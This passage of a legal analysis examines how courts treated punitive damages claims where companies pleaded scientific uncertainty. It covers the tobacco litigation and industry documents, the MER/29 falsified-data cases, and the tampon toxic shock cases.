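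Even so, by Hastings's account, scientific opinion was evenly divided until about 1956. Then in 1957 a joint committee of four American health organisations concluded that smoking was a cause of lung cancer. The World Health Organization agreed in 1960 and the U.S. Surgeon General in 1964. Hastings is not entirely consistent, since he also wrote that researchers had proved the link by 1953. Doll, who testified for Boeken, said that most scientists already knew of the link when the companies first denied it. On either view, the companies had some independent support when they adopted their position and very little ten years later.

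### How the companies produced doubt

In January 1954 the tobacco companies placed an advertisement called "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Firm Held Liable in Smoking Death*. They cited distinguished authorities for the claim that there was "no proof" smoking caused lung cancer, and said numerous scientists questioned the statistics. They promised to tell the public at once if they found smoking harmful, and announced a new body to fund research, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later the Council for Tobacco Research.

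Doll called the advertisement a "bald untruth". That seems too strong for its remark about scientific disagreement, which was arguably fair in early 1954. The advertisement's promise did the companies more damage later. Philip Morris's own expert, Richard Carchmann, testified in *Boeken* that the industry did not publicly admit that smoking was harmful until about 2000.

Much of what followed depended on careful wording. In 1957 the committee's scientific director said that nobody had found a substance in tobacco smoke known to cause cancer in humans. Hastings explained that this was literally true but misleading. Researchers had not identified the chemical responsible, but comparing smokers with non-smokers can show that smoking causes cancer even when nobody knows how.

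The companies also chose which authorities to cite. In 1965 the Tobacco Institute, their trade association, publicised the statistician Ronald Fisher's theory that some people's genes made them want to smoke and also made them prone to lung cancer. Such genes could produce the statistical link between smoking and lung cancer even if smoking were harmless, so the theory was worth testing. But studies in Sweden, Finland and the United States had already contradicted it in the 1950s, and Fisher had died in 1962. The Institute also publicised testimony to Congress by Bowman Gray, the president of R.J. Reynolds, that many scientists thought smoking had not been established as a cause of lung cancer or any other disease.

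A 1969 internal memorandum from Brown & Williamson, another manufacturer, contained the words "Doubt is our product" and described doubt as the best means of competing with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. In 1972 a vice president of the Tobacco Institute praised a 20-year strategy of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". Both documents are strong evidence of what the industry was trying to do, but less direct evidence of what anyone believed about cancer, because a person can campaign to keep a question open while sincerely thinking that it is open.

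The research council's records are more troubling. Judge H. Lee Sarokin, a federal trial judge in New Jersey, quoted some of them in *Haines v. Liggett Group* (1992), a suit over the death of a smoker named Peter Rossi. The Council told the public that its research was independent, but the companies' lawyers took part in its "special projects" programme. According to Sarokin, minutes from 1966 show that the Council and the Tobacco Institute were assigned to collect anti-smoking predictions "which have not come true". At a 1981 meeting of company lawyers, one lawyer explained that a proposal became a Council project if the Council's scientific director liked it and a lawyers' project if he did not. The same lawyer said of one study, "We did not want it out in the open."

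Lawyers who expect a lawsuit may properly hire experts and keep their work confidential. But the sorting meant that the public saw research selected to suit the companies and presented as the work of an independent body, while the lawyers could withhold unwelcome results. The major companies had also made a "gentlemen's agreement" in the 1950s not to test for cancer in animals. Justice Pashman's objection in *Beshada*, that an industry influences what science knows by deciding what to study, is stronger here than it was for asbestos.

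### Public denials and private views

In 1961 the Tobacco Institute stated that "the cause or causes of lung cancer continue to be unknown". A Liggett report from the same year described certain ingredients of cigarettes as "cancer-causing" and "cancer-promoting", according to *Cipollone v. Liggett Group*, an encyclopedia entry on a later suit. The report is hard to reconcile with the public statement, though it is not quite an admission that cigarettes cause lung cancer in people. A substance may cause tumours in laboratory animals at doses no smoker would receive.

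In his best-known memorandum, written in July 1963, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, Addison Yeaman, said that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". The Surgeon General's advisory committee was then preparing its report, but the company did not give it the nicotine research Yeaman was discussing. The report, published in January 1964, described smoking as a habit, because many experts then thought that an addictive drug had to be intoxicating. Yeaman was more guarded about lung cancer, which he listed among the effects of smoking only as something he assumed the committee would say. The memorandum is therefore strong evidence of his views on nicotine, but weaker evidence of his views on disease.

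The clearest private statement on disease came from Helmut Wakeham, head of research at Philip Morris. Soon after the Surgeon General's report, he wrote that there was "little basis for disputing the findings". The Tobacco Institute continued to dispute them, and the following year it publicised Gray's testimony about scientific uncertainty.

The record in *Boeken* was fullest on addiction. According to a 1959 Philip Morris memorandum, people smoked largely for the effects of nicotine. By 1969 the company's scientists regarded nicotine as a drug but feared that the Food and Drug Administration would regulate it if the public found out. In 1977, when a company scientist began to study nicotine withdrawal, her supervisor suggested to Thomas Osdene, a senior scientist, that he should "bury" any results that made nicotine look like morphine. Osdene also received reports at home from a German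 laboratory where the company did its sensitive health research, and destroyed them after reading them. Their contents are unknown, but a juror could reasonably infer that they did not help the company.

Former employees supplied details missing from the papers. William Farone, a chemist who joined Philip Morris in 1976, testified that Osdene said his mission was to "maintain the controversy". Farone took this to mean creating doubt about whether nicotine was addictive and whether smoking caused disease. Paul Mele, who worked in the company's rat laboratory from 1981 to 1984, said that his superiors would not let him publish a paper on nicotine tolerance, and that he had heard a company officer call smoking "addicting as hell". Both men testified for the plaintiff about conversations from many years earlier, but their evidence fits the memoranda. In 1994 tobacco executives told Congress under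 oath that smoking was neither addictive nor a cause of cancer.

### How the files reached juries

The companies had kept many of these papers secret by relying on attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. A company that ran its research through lawyers could claim that the results were privileged too. Under the crime-fraud exception, a client loses the privilege if it used the lawyer's services to further a crime or fraud. But the best proof of the fraud may be in the papers that plaintiffs are not allowed to see.

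Lawyers for the family of Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey smoker, first won access to thousands of internal documents in the 1980s. The plaintiff in *Haines* then asked for about 1,500 more, on the special projects. A magistrate judge ruled that they were privileged. Sarokin, who had also presided over the Cipollone case, read a selection in private, applied the crime-fraud exception and ordered the companies to hand the documents over. He wrote that the tobacco industry might be "the king of concealment and disinformation".

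A federal appeals court reversed Sarokin's order, as Tobacco Control Laws' *Haines v. Liggett Group, Inc., et al* records. It found that he had relied on evidence that was not before the magistrate judge and had not given the companies a proper chance to answer. It also removed him from the case because his language made him look partial. The court did not decide that the documents showed no wrongdoing, and judges in other states adopted the procedure it set out. In Florida, for example, Warner (1997) reviewed a trial court's decision to follow that procedure in the state's suit against the industry.

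Sarokin's order had not made the industry's internal papers public, but a leak did. Merrell Williams, a paralegal for a law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson, secretly copied thousands of pages of the company's papers. In 1994 an anonymous sender mailed about 4,000 pages to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. Newspapers reported Yeaman's remark about nicotine that spring, and the university put the papers online in 1995.

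The largest disclosure came from a suit that the State of Minnesota and a health insurer, Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota, brought in August 1994. After three days of hearings in July 1997, a court-appointed official reported on the documents that the companies claimed were privileged (Gehan, *Report of Special Master*). He found that the companies had misrepresented the risks of smoking to the public and used their lawyers to help them do it. The court let the companies argue their case at length and submit evidence in private before it rejected their claims of privilege. In April 1998 they handed over about 39,000 withheld documents, on top of millions of pages already disclosed. They settled the next month for more than $6 billion, before the jury reached a verdict.

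The exception has since reached other industries. In 2013 a New York appeals court ruled that asbestos plaintiffs were entitled to have a judge privately review a defendant's internal communications about studies it had funded (New York Appellate Digest, *"Crime-Fraud" Exception to Attorney-Client Privilege*, 2013). The studies cast doubt on the link between asbestos and cancer, and the plaintiffs were also entitled to a review of their underlying data.

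### Cipollone and the failure of a documents case

The Cipollone trial in 1988 shows that damaging documents do not guarantee punitive damages. Rose Cipollone had smoked since 1942 and died of lung cancer in 1984. Her husband Antonio sued Liggett, Philip Morris and Lorillard. The companies told the jury that there had been no fraud, only a legitimate difference of opinion about the health effects of smoking, and that nobody had yet proved it caused lung cancer. Halfway through the trial, Judge Sarokin refused to dismiss the conspiracy claim. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge Allows Tobacco Firms' Trial to Continue* quoted him as saying that the evidence permitted the jury to find a conspiracy "vast in its scope, devious in its purpose and devastating in its results".

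In answers reproduced in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc* (Becker, 1990), the jurors found no fraud by any of the three companies and no conspiracy to misrepresent or hide the risks before 1966. They did find that Liggett should have warned smokers before 1966 and that its failure to do so helped cause Mrs Cipollone's death, but they put 80 percent of the responsibility on her, which barred compensation for that failure under New Jersey law. They awarded Antonio $400,000 only because Liggett had broken a promise in its advertisements about the safety of its cigarettes.

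The jurors declined to explain their verdict to reporters. Their answers on fraud are ambiguous because fraud requires proof of several things, including that the smoker relied on the false statement. A juror could have thought the companies were lying and still answered no. The answer on conspiracy is closer to a rejection of the argument that the companies manufactured doubt. The jurors could also have awarded punitive damages on the form for the failure to warn alone, but they refused.

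In an earlier appeal, the federal court had also narrowed the case by holding that the warning-label statute barred claims over the companies' advertising and promotion after 1965. The jury therefore could not hold the companies liable for what they had said in the years when their scientific position was weakest. In 1990 Becker and his colleagues set aside the $400,000 award and ordered a new trial because of errors in the judge's instructions. The family eventually dropped the suit, which had cost their lawyers more than $2 million by the time of the verdict.

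### Boeken and the later awards

The Los Angeles jury in *Boeken* reached the opposite result in 2001. It found that Philip Morris had committed fraud and awarded $5,539,127 in compensation and $3 billion in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $100 million. Hastings's court cut it again to $50 million, about nine times the compensation, because the U.S. Supreme Court had indicated in 2003 that single-digit multiples were more likely to be constitutional.

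In 1999 a jury awarded another California plaintiff, Patricia Henley, $50 million in punitive damages, according to California Healthline's *State Supreme Court Upholds $10.5 Million in Damages Against Philip Morris*. In Jodie Bullock's case, also in California, the jury awarded $28 billion, which the trial court reduced to $28 million, as *Tobacco Company Punitive Damages Exceeding Single-Digit Ratio Upheld* (2006) reports. An appeal court later ordered a new trial on the amount because the judge had not told jurors that they must not punish Philip Morris for harm to people outside the case. Horvitz & Levy's *Bullock v. Philip Morris Court of Appeal opinion affirms 16:1 punitive damages* (2011) reports that the Court of Appeal then upheld punitive damages of 16 times the compensatory award.

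| Case | Compensation | Jury's punitive award | Punitive damages in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cipollone* (1988) | $400,000, later set aside | None | None |
| *Henley* (1999) | $1.5 million | $50 million | $9 million |
| *Boeken* (2001) | $5.5 million | $3 billion | $50 million |
| *Bullock* (first jury award) | $850,000 | $28 billion | $13.8 million |

The courts cut the awards in *Boeken* and *Bullock* because of their size and the conduct they punished, not because the science had been uncertain. In *Bullock*, the courts left the finding of oppression, fraud or malice in place.

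The documents surely contributed to the change, but comparing the two trials does not isolate their effect. The *Cipollone* jurors also saw internal papers, including the 1972 memorandum about creating doubt. The *Boeken* jurors also heard from company scientists and learned that Philip Morris added urea to its tobacco, which made the nicotine act faster. By 2001 the executives had testified to Congress, and the industry had agreed to pay billions of dollars to the states. The later jury was probably much less willing to give a cigarette company the benefit of the doubt.

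*Boeken* is a weaker precedent on scientific uncertainty than the size of the award suggests. On appeal, Philip Morris argued mainly that Boeken had not relied on its statements. It did not challenge the evidence that it had misled the public with intent to defraud, so the appeal court did not have to decide whether a company might honestly have thought the question open.

### A racketeering judgment on what the companies knew

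The fullest findings on what the companies knew come from *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), which was not a punitive damages case. The federal government sued under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, which Congress wrote with organised crime in mind but which also covers schemes to defraud the public. Judge Gladys Kessler refused the companies' demand for a jury and decided the facts herself after a trial of about nine months.

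Kessler found that from at least 1953 until at least 2000 the companies had repeatedly and falsely denied that smoking harmed health. They had told the public that the link with disease was an "open question" while their own scientists, executives and public relations staff wrote otherwise. She quoted Wakeham's admission about the Surgeon General's report as an example. An appeals court upheld the core of her judgment in 2009. The companies had argued that she found a guilty state of mind by combining what different employees knew, but the court thought she could fairly infer that senior executives had made or approved statements they knew to be false or misleading.

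Someone seeking punitive damages could not simply rely on that judgment. The government had to meet only the ordinary civil standard of proof, and an individual smoker must still prove that the companies' conduct harmed her. The government's task was harder in one way, because fraud requires an intent to deceive and malice does not.

Kessler's remedies were forward-looking. Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al* (2006) reports that she required the companies to keep publishing internal documents from smoking lawsuits for 15 years and dissolved several industry associations. She also ordered corrective advertising and banned terms such as "light" and "low tar", but exempted Liggett from her order, according to CancerNetwork's *Big Tobacco Conspired to Lie About Smoking Risks*. Liggett had broken with the rest of the industry in 1997 by admitting that smoking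 causes disease.

### What smokers already knew

The companies have long replied, with some justification, that smokers had the same public information as everyone else. Antonio Cipollone repeatedly showed his wife reports that linked smoking with cancer, and she prayed to Saint Jude that she would not get it. After 1965 every packet she bought carried a warning. The jury plainly thought she knew the risk she was taking.

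The argument that the smoker knew of the danger works much better against a claim for compensation than against punishment. What a smoker knew bears on whether the company's statements misled her and how far she was to blame, while punitive damages depend on what the company knew and did. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the question was open. In 1988 the companies told the jury both that nobody had proved smoking caused lung cancer and that Mrs Cipollone was a well-informed woman who had ignored the danger. A lawyer could answer that she knew of the accusation and not of a proven fact, but then she knew only of a danger that the companies said was still in dispute.

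Philip Morris made the same argument in *Boeken*, claiming that its fraud was not very blameworthy because the risks had been public knowledge for decades. Hastings rejected this, partly because the company had created a false controversy. Boeken had testified that he heard the companies' denials in the 1960s and believed them over the Surgeon General. Smokers who badly want to keep smoking tend to believe whichever side tells them they can, and Hastings thought the jury could infer that Philip Morris knew this and counted on it. Smokers also lacked some of the information. They could read about the cancer studies in the newspaper, but they had no way to see the company's own research on nicotine or know what it added to the tobacco.

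### Sincere doubters

The other reply is that some people in the industry honestly doubted that smoking caused disease. Some probably did, particularly in the early 1950s, when respected scientists with no ties to the industry were also unconvinced.

A company that relies on scientific doubters has difficulty showing that it shared their opinion. A sceptical chemist is little help if the company's head of research has written that the findings are sound. The company needs evidence that the people who approved its public statements shared the chemist's doubts. In the asbestos cases, Pittsburgh Corning could point to its own physician's record of a conversation with a sceptical government scientist, and the Maryland court counted this in its favour. Philip Morris, by contrast, had a head of research who accepted the Surgeon General's findings and a senior scientist who was destroying reports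 at home. Courts have also been more receptive to disagreement that the defendant did not create, as in the talc and glyphosate cases.

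## Drug and device makers and the argument from approval and weak evidence

Drug makers start from a better position than cigarette companies did, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews their evidence before they can sell a new drug. They usually defend against punitive damages by arguing that the FDA approved the product, that the early signs of trouble were few and ambiguous, and that the company strengthened its warnings as the evidence grew. A company with a useful drug can add that withdrawing it too soon would also have hurt people.

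In a blog post on a 2022 talc ruling, the defence lawyer Eric Alexander argues that honest debate over whether a drug causes a condition can go on for years. If research eventually shows that it does, he writes, the earlier debate does not prove negligence, let alone indifference. This seems right if the company gave regulators honest data and looked into early signs of harm, but plaintiffs have disputed both points.

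### How evidence against a product builds up

The first sign of trouble a manufacturer receives is often a case report, in which a doctor describes a patient who took a drug and then became ill. Case reports prove little, because people fall ill for many reasons and one report doesn't show how many others took the drug without harm. Biggs (1973), in *Hoffman v. Sterling Drug, Inc*, described numerous letters that doctors sent the defendants between 1956 and 1960, asking whether Aralen, a form of chloroquine, might have caused patients taking it to lose their vision. A defence witness conceded that a published article made it likely that chloroquine might be involved, but he pointed out that the article concerned chloroquine sulfate and the company sold chloroquine phosphate. When the evidence consists of case reports, a company can nearly always find such a distinction, and some of these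 distinctions turn out to matter.

Observational studies are stronger. Researchers compare people who used a product with people who did not, or people who have a disease with people who do not. But users may differ from non-users in some other way that explains the result. A randomized trial deals with this by assigning patients to the drug or a placebo by chance, so that the groups should differ only in what they take.

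Even a good trial can miss a rare harm. Suppose 2,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular injury. If each patient's risk is p, the chance of seeing no injuries is (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls below 5 percent only when p is greater than about 3/2,000, or one in 670, so the trial can't rule out an injury that strikes one patient in a thousand. It also can't detect an injury that takes a year to appear if the patients were followed for only six months.

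A danger seldom becomes known on a single date. The plaintiff will point to the first alarming letter and the company to the study that settled the matter, which may have come years later. For punitive damages, the jury has to decide what the managers believed between those dates.

### MER/29 and the falsified data

MER/29 was a cholesterol drug made by a division of Richardson-Merrell. The FDA cleared it for sale in April 1960, and about 400,000 people took it before the company withdrew it two years later. Doctors reported 490 cases of cataracts. In 1967 two appeal courts reviewed punitive awards over the drug and reached opposite results.

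In *Roginsky v. Richardson-Merrell, Inc*, Friendly (1967), writing for a federal appeals court applying New York law, upheld $17,500 in compensation for Sidney Roginsky but threw out the jury's $100,000 in punitive damages. A few months later, the California Court of Appeal's *Toole v. Richardson-Merrell Inc* upheld $175,000 in compensation and $250,000 in punitive damages for Allen Toole, who had lost the lenses of both eyes. The trial judge had already halved the jury's $500,000 punitive award.

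The approval was a poor defence because the company's application to the FDA contained false data. After a study in monkeys, a senior scientist named Van Maanen told a laboratory technician, Beulah Jordan, to record false body weights and extend the records past the dates the animals had died. According to the California account, he also had her add an imaginary monkey. She protested to her supervisor, who told her to do as Van Maanen said and be quiet. In one rat study, every animal on the high dose died, but the application reported that half had. It also left out abnormal blood changes that the company had seen repeatedly in animals.

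Eye damage appeared before the launch too. According to the California Court of Appeal, nine out of ten rats in a study that ended in January 1960 developed opacities, or cloudy patches, in their eyes. The company told the FDA that 8 of 20 rats had a mild inflammation. It did not report another study, which ended the next month with opacities in 25 of 36 rats.

Friendly's main reason for reversing the punitive award was that New York law allowed punitive damages against a corporation only if its officers or directors had ordered the misconduct, taken part in it or approved it after finding out. Van Maanen reported to a vice president, Harold Werner, and Friendly found no evidence that Werner or anyone above him knew of the false chart. California had a similar rule but applied it more loosely. Its Court of Appeal thought Van Maanen was senior enough that his conduct alone made the company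 liable. It also thought the jury could infer that vice presidents knew the true test results, since the company had run the experiments for years and was so enthusiastic about the drug. One vice president, Robert Woodward, had admitted in a memorandum that "the full body of company knowledge" did not accompany a later application.

The courts also disagreed about Merrell's silence after an outside warning. In January 1961 Merck, a rival that had made its own supply of the drug, reported cataracts in test animals. Merrell sent scientists to Merck's laboratory and decided to repeat the experiment, but did not tell the FDA or doctors. Friendly thought repeating the experiment was sensible because Merck had used beagles, which are prone to cataracts. The rules at the time did not require Merrell to report another company's results.

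Roginsky argued that executives had kept quiet because they feared the FDA would demand a stronger warning or take the drug off the market. Friendly was willing to assume this but still found no recklessness, because in his view the question was whether the executives feared that MER/29 would harm patients. The two who made the main decisions, Werner and the division's president, Frank Getman, were taking the drug themselves.

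This distinction is perhaps the most useful one in the opinion for a company that pleads scientific uncertainty. An executive can sincerely think a drug is safe and also think that a cautious official would overreact to the data. Getman and Werner took the drug themselves, which is much better evidence of sincerity than anything they could have said in court. But Friendly separated the fear that the drug was dangerous too sharply from the fear that officials would overreact. People who withhold a result usually do so because they can see what a reader would conclude from it, so concealment is at least some evidence that they saw the danger. The California court treated it as such evidence. It also relied on what the company said while withholding the results, including its statement to salesmen that there was no longer "any valid question" about the drug's safety.

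Friendly put weight on the fact that, as far as management knew, 4,000 test animals, 2,000 closely observed patients and 100,000 ordinary users had shown no cataracts. The last figure offered limited reassurance, because in January 1961 the drug had been on sale for only seven months and most people who took it stopped within three. When Merrell repeated Merck's experiment, the first dog developed a cataract six months after its first dose. Merrell's managers could not have known about that delay in January, but they did know that the drug was meant for long-term use and that their own label described its long-term effects as unknown.

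### What Merrell did as the evidence grew

The evidence of harm grew much stronger in October 1961, when Merrell learned that a dog in its own experiment had gone blind and the Mayo Clinic reported cataracts in two patients. Within a day or so the company asked the FDA for permission to send a warning letter to doctors. FDA officials thought the draft too weak and insisted on a stronger one, which went out on 1 December.

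Friendly saw a company responding too optimistically to new evidence. Three outside specialists had advised it to keep selling the drug with a better warning. The draft warning letter would not have been the final version, and sending a weak letter immediately might have served patients better than sending a strong one six weeks later. The California court described the same weeks very differently. FDA officials told Merrell's executives that the drug should come off the market, and Woodward replied that it was the most important drug in the company's history and that they would defend it at every step. When the FDA demanded all of Merrell's data on side effects, the company's response left out a test in which every female rat had developed eye opacities.

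Part of the difference comes from the standard of proof. Friendly required a plaintiff to have "clearly established" conduct close to criminality, and he went through the evidence item by item. The California trial judge had refused to tell jurors that the law allows punitive damages only in the clearest cases, and the appeal court approved that refusal. The appeal court resolved every conflict in the evidence in Toole's favour, and later conceded that it had minimised the evidence that helped the company. The two courts' records also differed because the cases were tried separately.

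Friendly had a further concern, which had nothing to do with what Merrell knew. Several hundred people had sued over MER/29. If each won $100,000, the total would run to tens of millions of dollars, compared with the $80,000 criminal fine Merrell paid after pleading no contest to eight counts of withholding information from the FDA or making false statements to it. He doubted that a manufacturer under federal regulation needed the extra deterrent, and said that New York's highest court should think seriously about ruling it out for drugs. He had no power to change New York law himself. (Some legislatures have since barred punitive damages for approved drugs, with exceptions.)

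Friendly called the case "a close one", and one of the three judges dissented. A different panel might well have upheld the award. Still, Friendly described a real pattern when he portrayed Merrell's executives as so convinced of the drug's value that they stayed optimistic longer than they should have. He argued that courts should make some allowance for the tendency to stick with a decision, especially after a large investment, when a useful discovery is at stake. But a large investment also gives a company a motive to disregard the danger.

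### Tampons and the failure to investigate

Friendly gave three examples of conduct he would have considered reckless: a company sold a drug with no testing programme, its managers knew that the tests had revealed a serious danger or left an important gap, or it learned of a danger after the launch and deliberately ignored it. A company that never looks for a danger has a simpler defence, because it can truthfully say that it did not know. The tampon cases tested this defence.

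In February 1980 Lynette West, a 20-year-old student in California, went into shock and nearly died while using an "o.b." tampon made by Johnson & Johnson Products. Her doctors did not know what was wrong. A Colorado physician had described toxic shock syndrome only two years earlier, in children. The federal Center for Disease Control linked the syndrome to menstruation in May 1980 and to tampons in June. It then traced the symptoms to a toxin from a strain of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*.

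Johnson & Johnson Products argued that the danger of toxic shock was unknown and unknowable when West was injured, so the company could not have disregarded it. This was a much stronger plea of ignorance than the asbestos makers could offer. West's own lawyer told the jury that it would be "silly" to say the company should have warned of toxic shock before the government identified the problem. The jury nevertheless awarded her $500,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut these to $100,000 and $1 million, and the California Court of Appeal upheld the reduced award in *West v. Johnson & Johnson Products, Inc* (Brauer, 1985).

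The case for punishment rested on a more general danger that the company did know about. Between 1971 and 1973 a sister company had studied vaginal bacteria and found that they multiply rapidly during menstruation. About 6 percent of the women tested carried *Staphylococcus aureus*. One of the scientists had told the company much of this. From 1975 the company also received complaints from customers and doctors. By the time West fell ill, about 150 of them had been serious. Many described vaginal infections. One woman had fever, diarrhoea and dizziness, and fainted on the subway. Her doctor found an old tampon, apparently forgotten.

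The company responded by asking for the unused tampons and checking their size, shape and durability. It then sent the customer a refund, a coupon or another product such as shampoo. It did no further safety testing. Its research director testified that there were too few letters to suggest anything more than chance, and the figures partly support him. The company had sold 70 million units over seven years, and the trial judge called the number of complaints comparatively small. But the company could not know whether the infections were due to chance, because it had never studied whether tampons caused infection.

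Brauer set out what the jury could have concluded, step by step:

1. Adequate testing would have revealed a link between tampons and vaginal infection, and eventually toxic shock.
2. The company's testing was inadequate.
3. The company made a conscious decision not to test further, even as complaints kept arriving.
4. It therefore consciously disregarded the safety of others.

The step from infection to toxic shock is the weakest. West's experts said that testing in 1977 or 1978 would have exposed the syndrome much sooner, but one of them also admitted that he did not know whether anyone could have predicted it in the form it took. Brauer pointed out that the government's scientists had found the cause within three to four weeks, almost without help. That comparison makes the plaintiff's case look stronger than it is, because those scientists began with dozens of sick women and a recognisable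 set of symptoms. A company in 1977 would have been looking for a disease that nobody had yet described in tampon users.

The last step is also doubtful. A microbiologist told the jury that the company's failure to investigate was "conscious" and disregarded a serious problem. He was qualified to say which tests a careful manufacturer would run, but had no special insight into what the company's managers were thinking. Brauer nonetheless treated the lack of such testimony in *Kehm v. Procter & Gamble*, another toxic shock case, as a reason to distinguish it. The *Kehm* jury found the manufacturer of a rival tampon liable for a woman's death but refused to award punitive damages.

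### When not testing amounts to conscious disregard

Brauer relied on *Hilliard v. A.H. Robins* (1983), an earlier California decision about the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. Robins had heard from its own employees and others that the device caused infections, and kept selling it unchanged. The court accepted that a conscious decision not to test the device could justify punitive damages. The plaintiff had pelvic inflammatory disease, an infection similar to those Robins had heard about. That makes *Hilliard* a more convincing case than *West*, in which most of the complaints concerned far milder illnesses than the plaintiff's.

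Friendly took a narrower view of failure to investigate. In February 1961 a Los Angeles cardiologist told Merrell that a former patient on MER/29 had reportedly developed cataracts. A company doctor asked for the files several times, then did nothing more for months. Friendly agreed that a jury could call this negligent, but thought it reckless only if the company already had reason to be seriously worried that the drug caused cataracts in people. Maryland's asbestos rule on deliberate avoidance has a similar limit.

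On Friendly's approach, Johnson & Johnson Products would probably have escaped punishment, because nothing in *West* suggests that the company's managers suspected a deadly disease. Under *West*, it was enough that they knew of a related hazard, kept receiving complaints and chose not to investigate further. That rule gives companies a good reason to follow up complaints, whereas Friendly's gives them little reason to. But it also allows a jury to punish a company for a danger that no one in it had imagined.

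*West* is also a less secure precedent than it looks. The jury instruction on malice required conscious disregard, but not the "despicable conduct" that California's statute now also requires. Brauer asked whether substantial evidence supported the verdict, but did not discuss whether that evidence was clear and convincing. The company had also hurt its case by failing to hand over the notebooks from the 1971–73 research. The trial judge told jurors how to treat deliberate suppression of evidence by a party and left them to decide whether it had happened.

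### Playtex and a risk already in the literature

By April 1983, when Betty O'Gilvie of Wichita, Kansas, died of toxic shock syndrome, tampon manufacturers could no longer say that the disease was unknown. She had read the warning that came with Playtex tampons and had asked her doctor whether she had the syndrome, but he diagnosed scarlet fever. The jury found the doctor 20 percent at fault and Playtex 80 percent, and awarded about $1.5 million in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages.

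The dispute was now about what the evidence meant. Osterholm, Davis and colleagues, in *Toxic shock syndrome*, an early study of patients in Minnesota, Wisconsin and elsewhere, found that a tampon's absorbency was the best predictor of risk, but they still described the relation between tampon use and the disease as unclear. In laboratory tests reported in *Toxic shock syndrome Staphylococcus aureus* (1984), tampons of regular absorbency reduced the bacterium's output of toxin by a factor of two to four. Many of the more absorbent tampons also reduced it, and only one increased the amount of toxin per cell. As late as 1990, Lanes and Rothman, in *Tampon Absorbency, Composition and Oxygen-Content and Risk of Toxic Shock Syndrome*, noted that laboratory studies had not corroborated the link with absorbency reported in two studies of patients.

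The link with tampons in general was far stronger. *The relationship of tampon characteristics to menstrual toxic shock syndrome* compared 285 cases from 1983 and 1984 with women of the same age in national surveys. The odds ratio for tampon use was 32.8 (95 percent confidence interval 15.5 to 69.6). Because the disease is rare, this means that tampon users were roughly 33 times as likely to develop it as non-users. If the association is causal, the chance that a tampon was responsible for any given case among users is about 97 percent, using the formula (R − 1)/R, where R is the relative risk. Doctors who had heard about tampons may have been quicker to report cases among users, but this bias would have to be enormous to explain the result.

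Playtex could therefore reasonably argue that nobody understood how absorbent tampons caused toxic shock, but its argument that there was no danger was weak. Seymour (1987), in *O'Gilvie v. International Playtex, Inc*, found "abundant evidence" that Playtex had deliberately disregarded studies and medical reports linking high absorbency to the disease. Playtex knew that other manufacturers were changing or withdrawing their most absorbent products in response to the same information, yet it advertised the absorbency of its own. It also knew that its tampons absorbed far more than necessary.

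Rival companies' conduct is useful evidence when the science is unsettled, because it shows how others with the same financial interest in thinking their products safe read the same studies. It does not prove what Playtex's managers believed, since competitors may act from excessive caution or fear of lawsuits. Playtex's advertising is harder to explain away. A company that honestly thought the evidence too weak to justify a change might have kept its product as it was, but Playtex treated its competitors' retreat as a sales opportunity.

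The Los Angeles Times' *Court Overturns $11-Million Award in Tampon Death* reported that the same appeals court had at first thrown out the judgment and ordered a new trial. Judge Seth dissented from the 1987 decision, arguing that this was a medical malpractice case because the warning had led Mrs O'Gilvie to ask a doctor the right question and he had answered it incorrectly.

The trial judge had cut the punitive damages to $1.35 million after Playtex agreed to stop selling some products and improve its warnings. Seymour restored the full $10 million because what a company does after the verdict does not show its state of mind before the injury. She added that the reduction rewarded Playtex for continuing its misconduct long enough to bargain over ending it. Improving a warning as evidence grows can support a defence, but only if the company does it before the plaintiff is hurt.

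### How much protection approval gives

Playtex's warning met the FDA's requirements, and the trial judge told the jury so. Seymour held that under Kansas law this was evidence of due care but not conclusive, because a reasonable manufacturer might have done more. Compliance also did not rule out punitive damages if there was enough evidence of reckless indifference. This rule makes sense when the agency has set a minimum standard and the company knows of a reason to exceed it.

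Approval should carry more weight when the agency had all of the company's evidence and independently judged the product acceptable, because a manager who relies on that judgment has good reason to believe the product is safe. Even then, plaintiffs may argue about how the company presented the evidence. Horvitz & Levy describe a suit against Johnson & Johnson over a product whose label warned of severe allergic reactions but did not mention skin reddening, blisters or rash. The company had given the FDA all the relevant data. The plaintiff claimed that the company acted with malice by placing the data in a huge submission without drawing attention to this risk. The trial judge allowed the claim for punitive damages to go forward, and the California Court of Appeal upheld the decision in an unpublished opinion.

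That ruling decided only that the claim could proceed. If courts pushed the theory far, a manufacturer that submits everything could be punished for submitting too much. The theory is more persuasive if internal documents show that someone recognised the risk and wanted the agency to miss it. One of Woodward's memoranda at Merrell comes close to showing this. In March 1961 he wrote that the company had not changed its literature because it was "afraid to 'stir the pot' in Washington". But he wrote this while recommending a new warning about thinning hair, after 51 reports from about 300,000 users, and Friendly gave the company credit for following his advice.

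### When the science favours the defendant

If research shows before trial that a drug did not cause the plaintiff's illness, the claim for compensation fails and punitive damages fail with it, no matter how damaging the company's internal documents are. The jury never considers what the managers believed. The standard example is the litigation over Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. In the 1995 appeal, the plaintiffs' statistics on birth defects fell short of the relative risk that the court required.

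Uncertainty about causation helps a company much less if it does not defeat the claim. Roginsky's cataracts were in a part of the lens where age-related cataracts usually form, and he was in his sixties when his doctor diagnosed them. Friendly said the defence experts might well have convinced him, but he left the jury's finding in place. In West's case, the company's experts said she had scarlet fever, because doctors had found streptococcus in her throat and she had recovered on penicillin. Her experts replied that her symptoms fitted toxic shock and that the hospital laboratory had never looked for staphylococcus. The jury believed her experts and could then consider punitive damages, even though the diagnosis was open to real doubt.

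Research published after the verdict showing that a product is safe would undermine the jury's finding that it injured the plaintiff. It would not show that the jury had misjudged the managers, who may have believed the product was dangerous and sold it anyway. If the product injured nobody, the company would have paid punitive damages for recklessness that did no harm.

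## Talc, glyphosate and disagreement among independent experts

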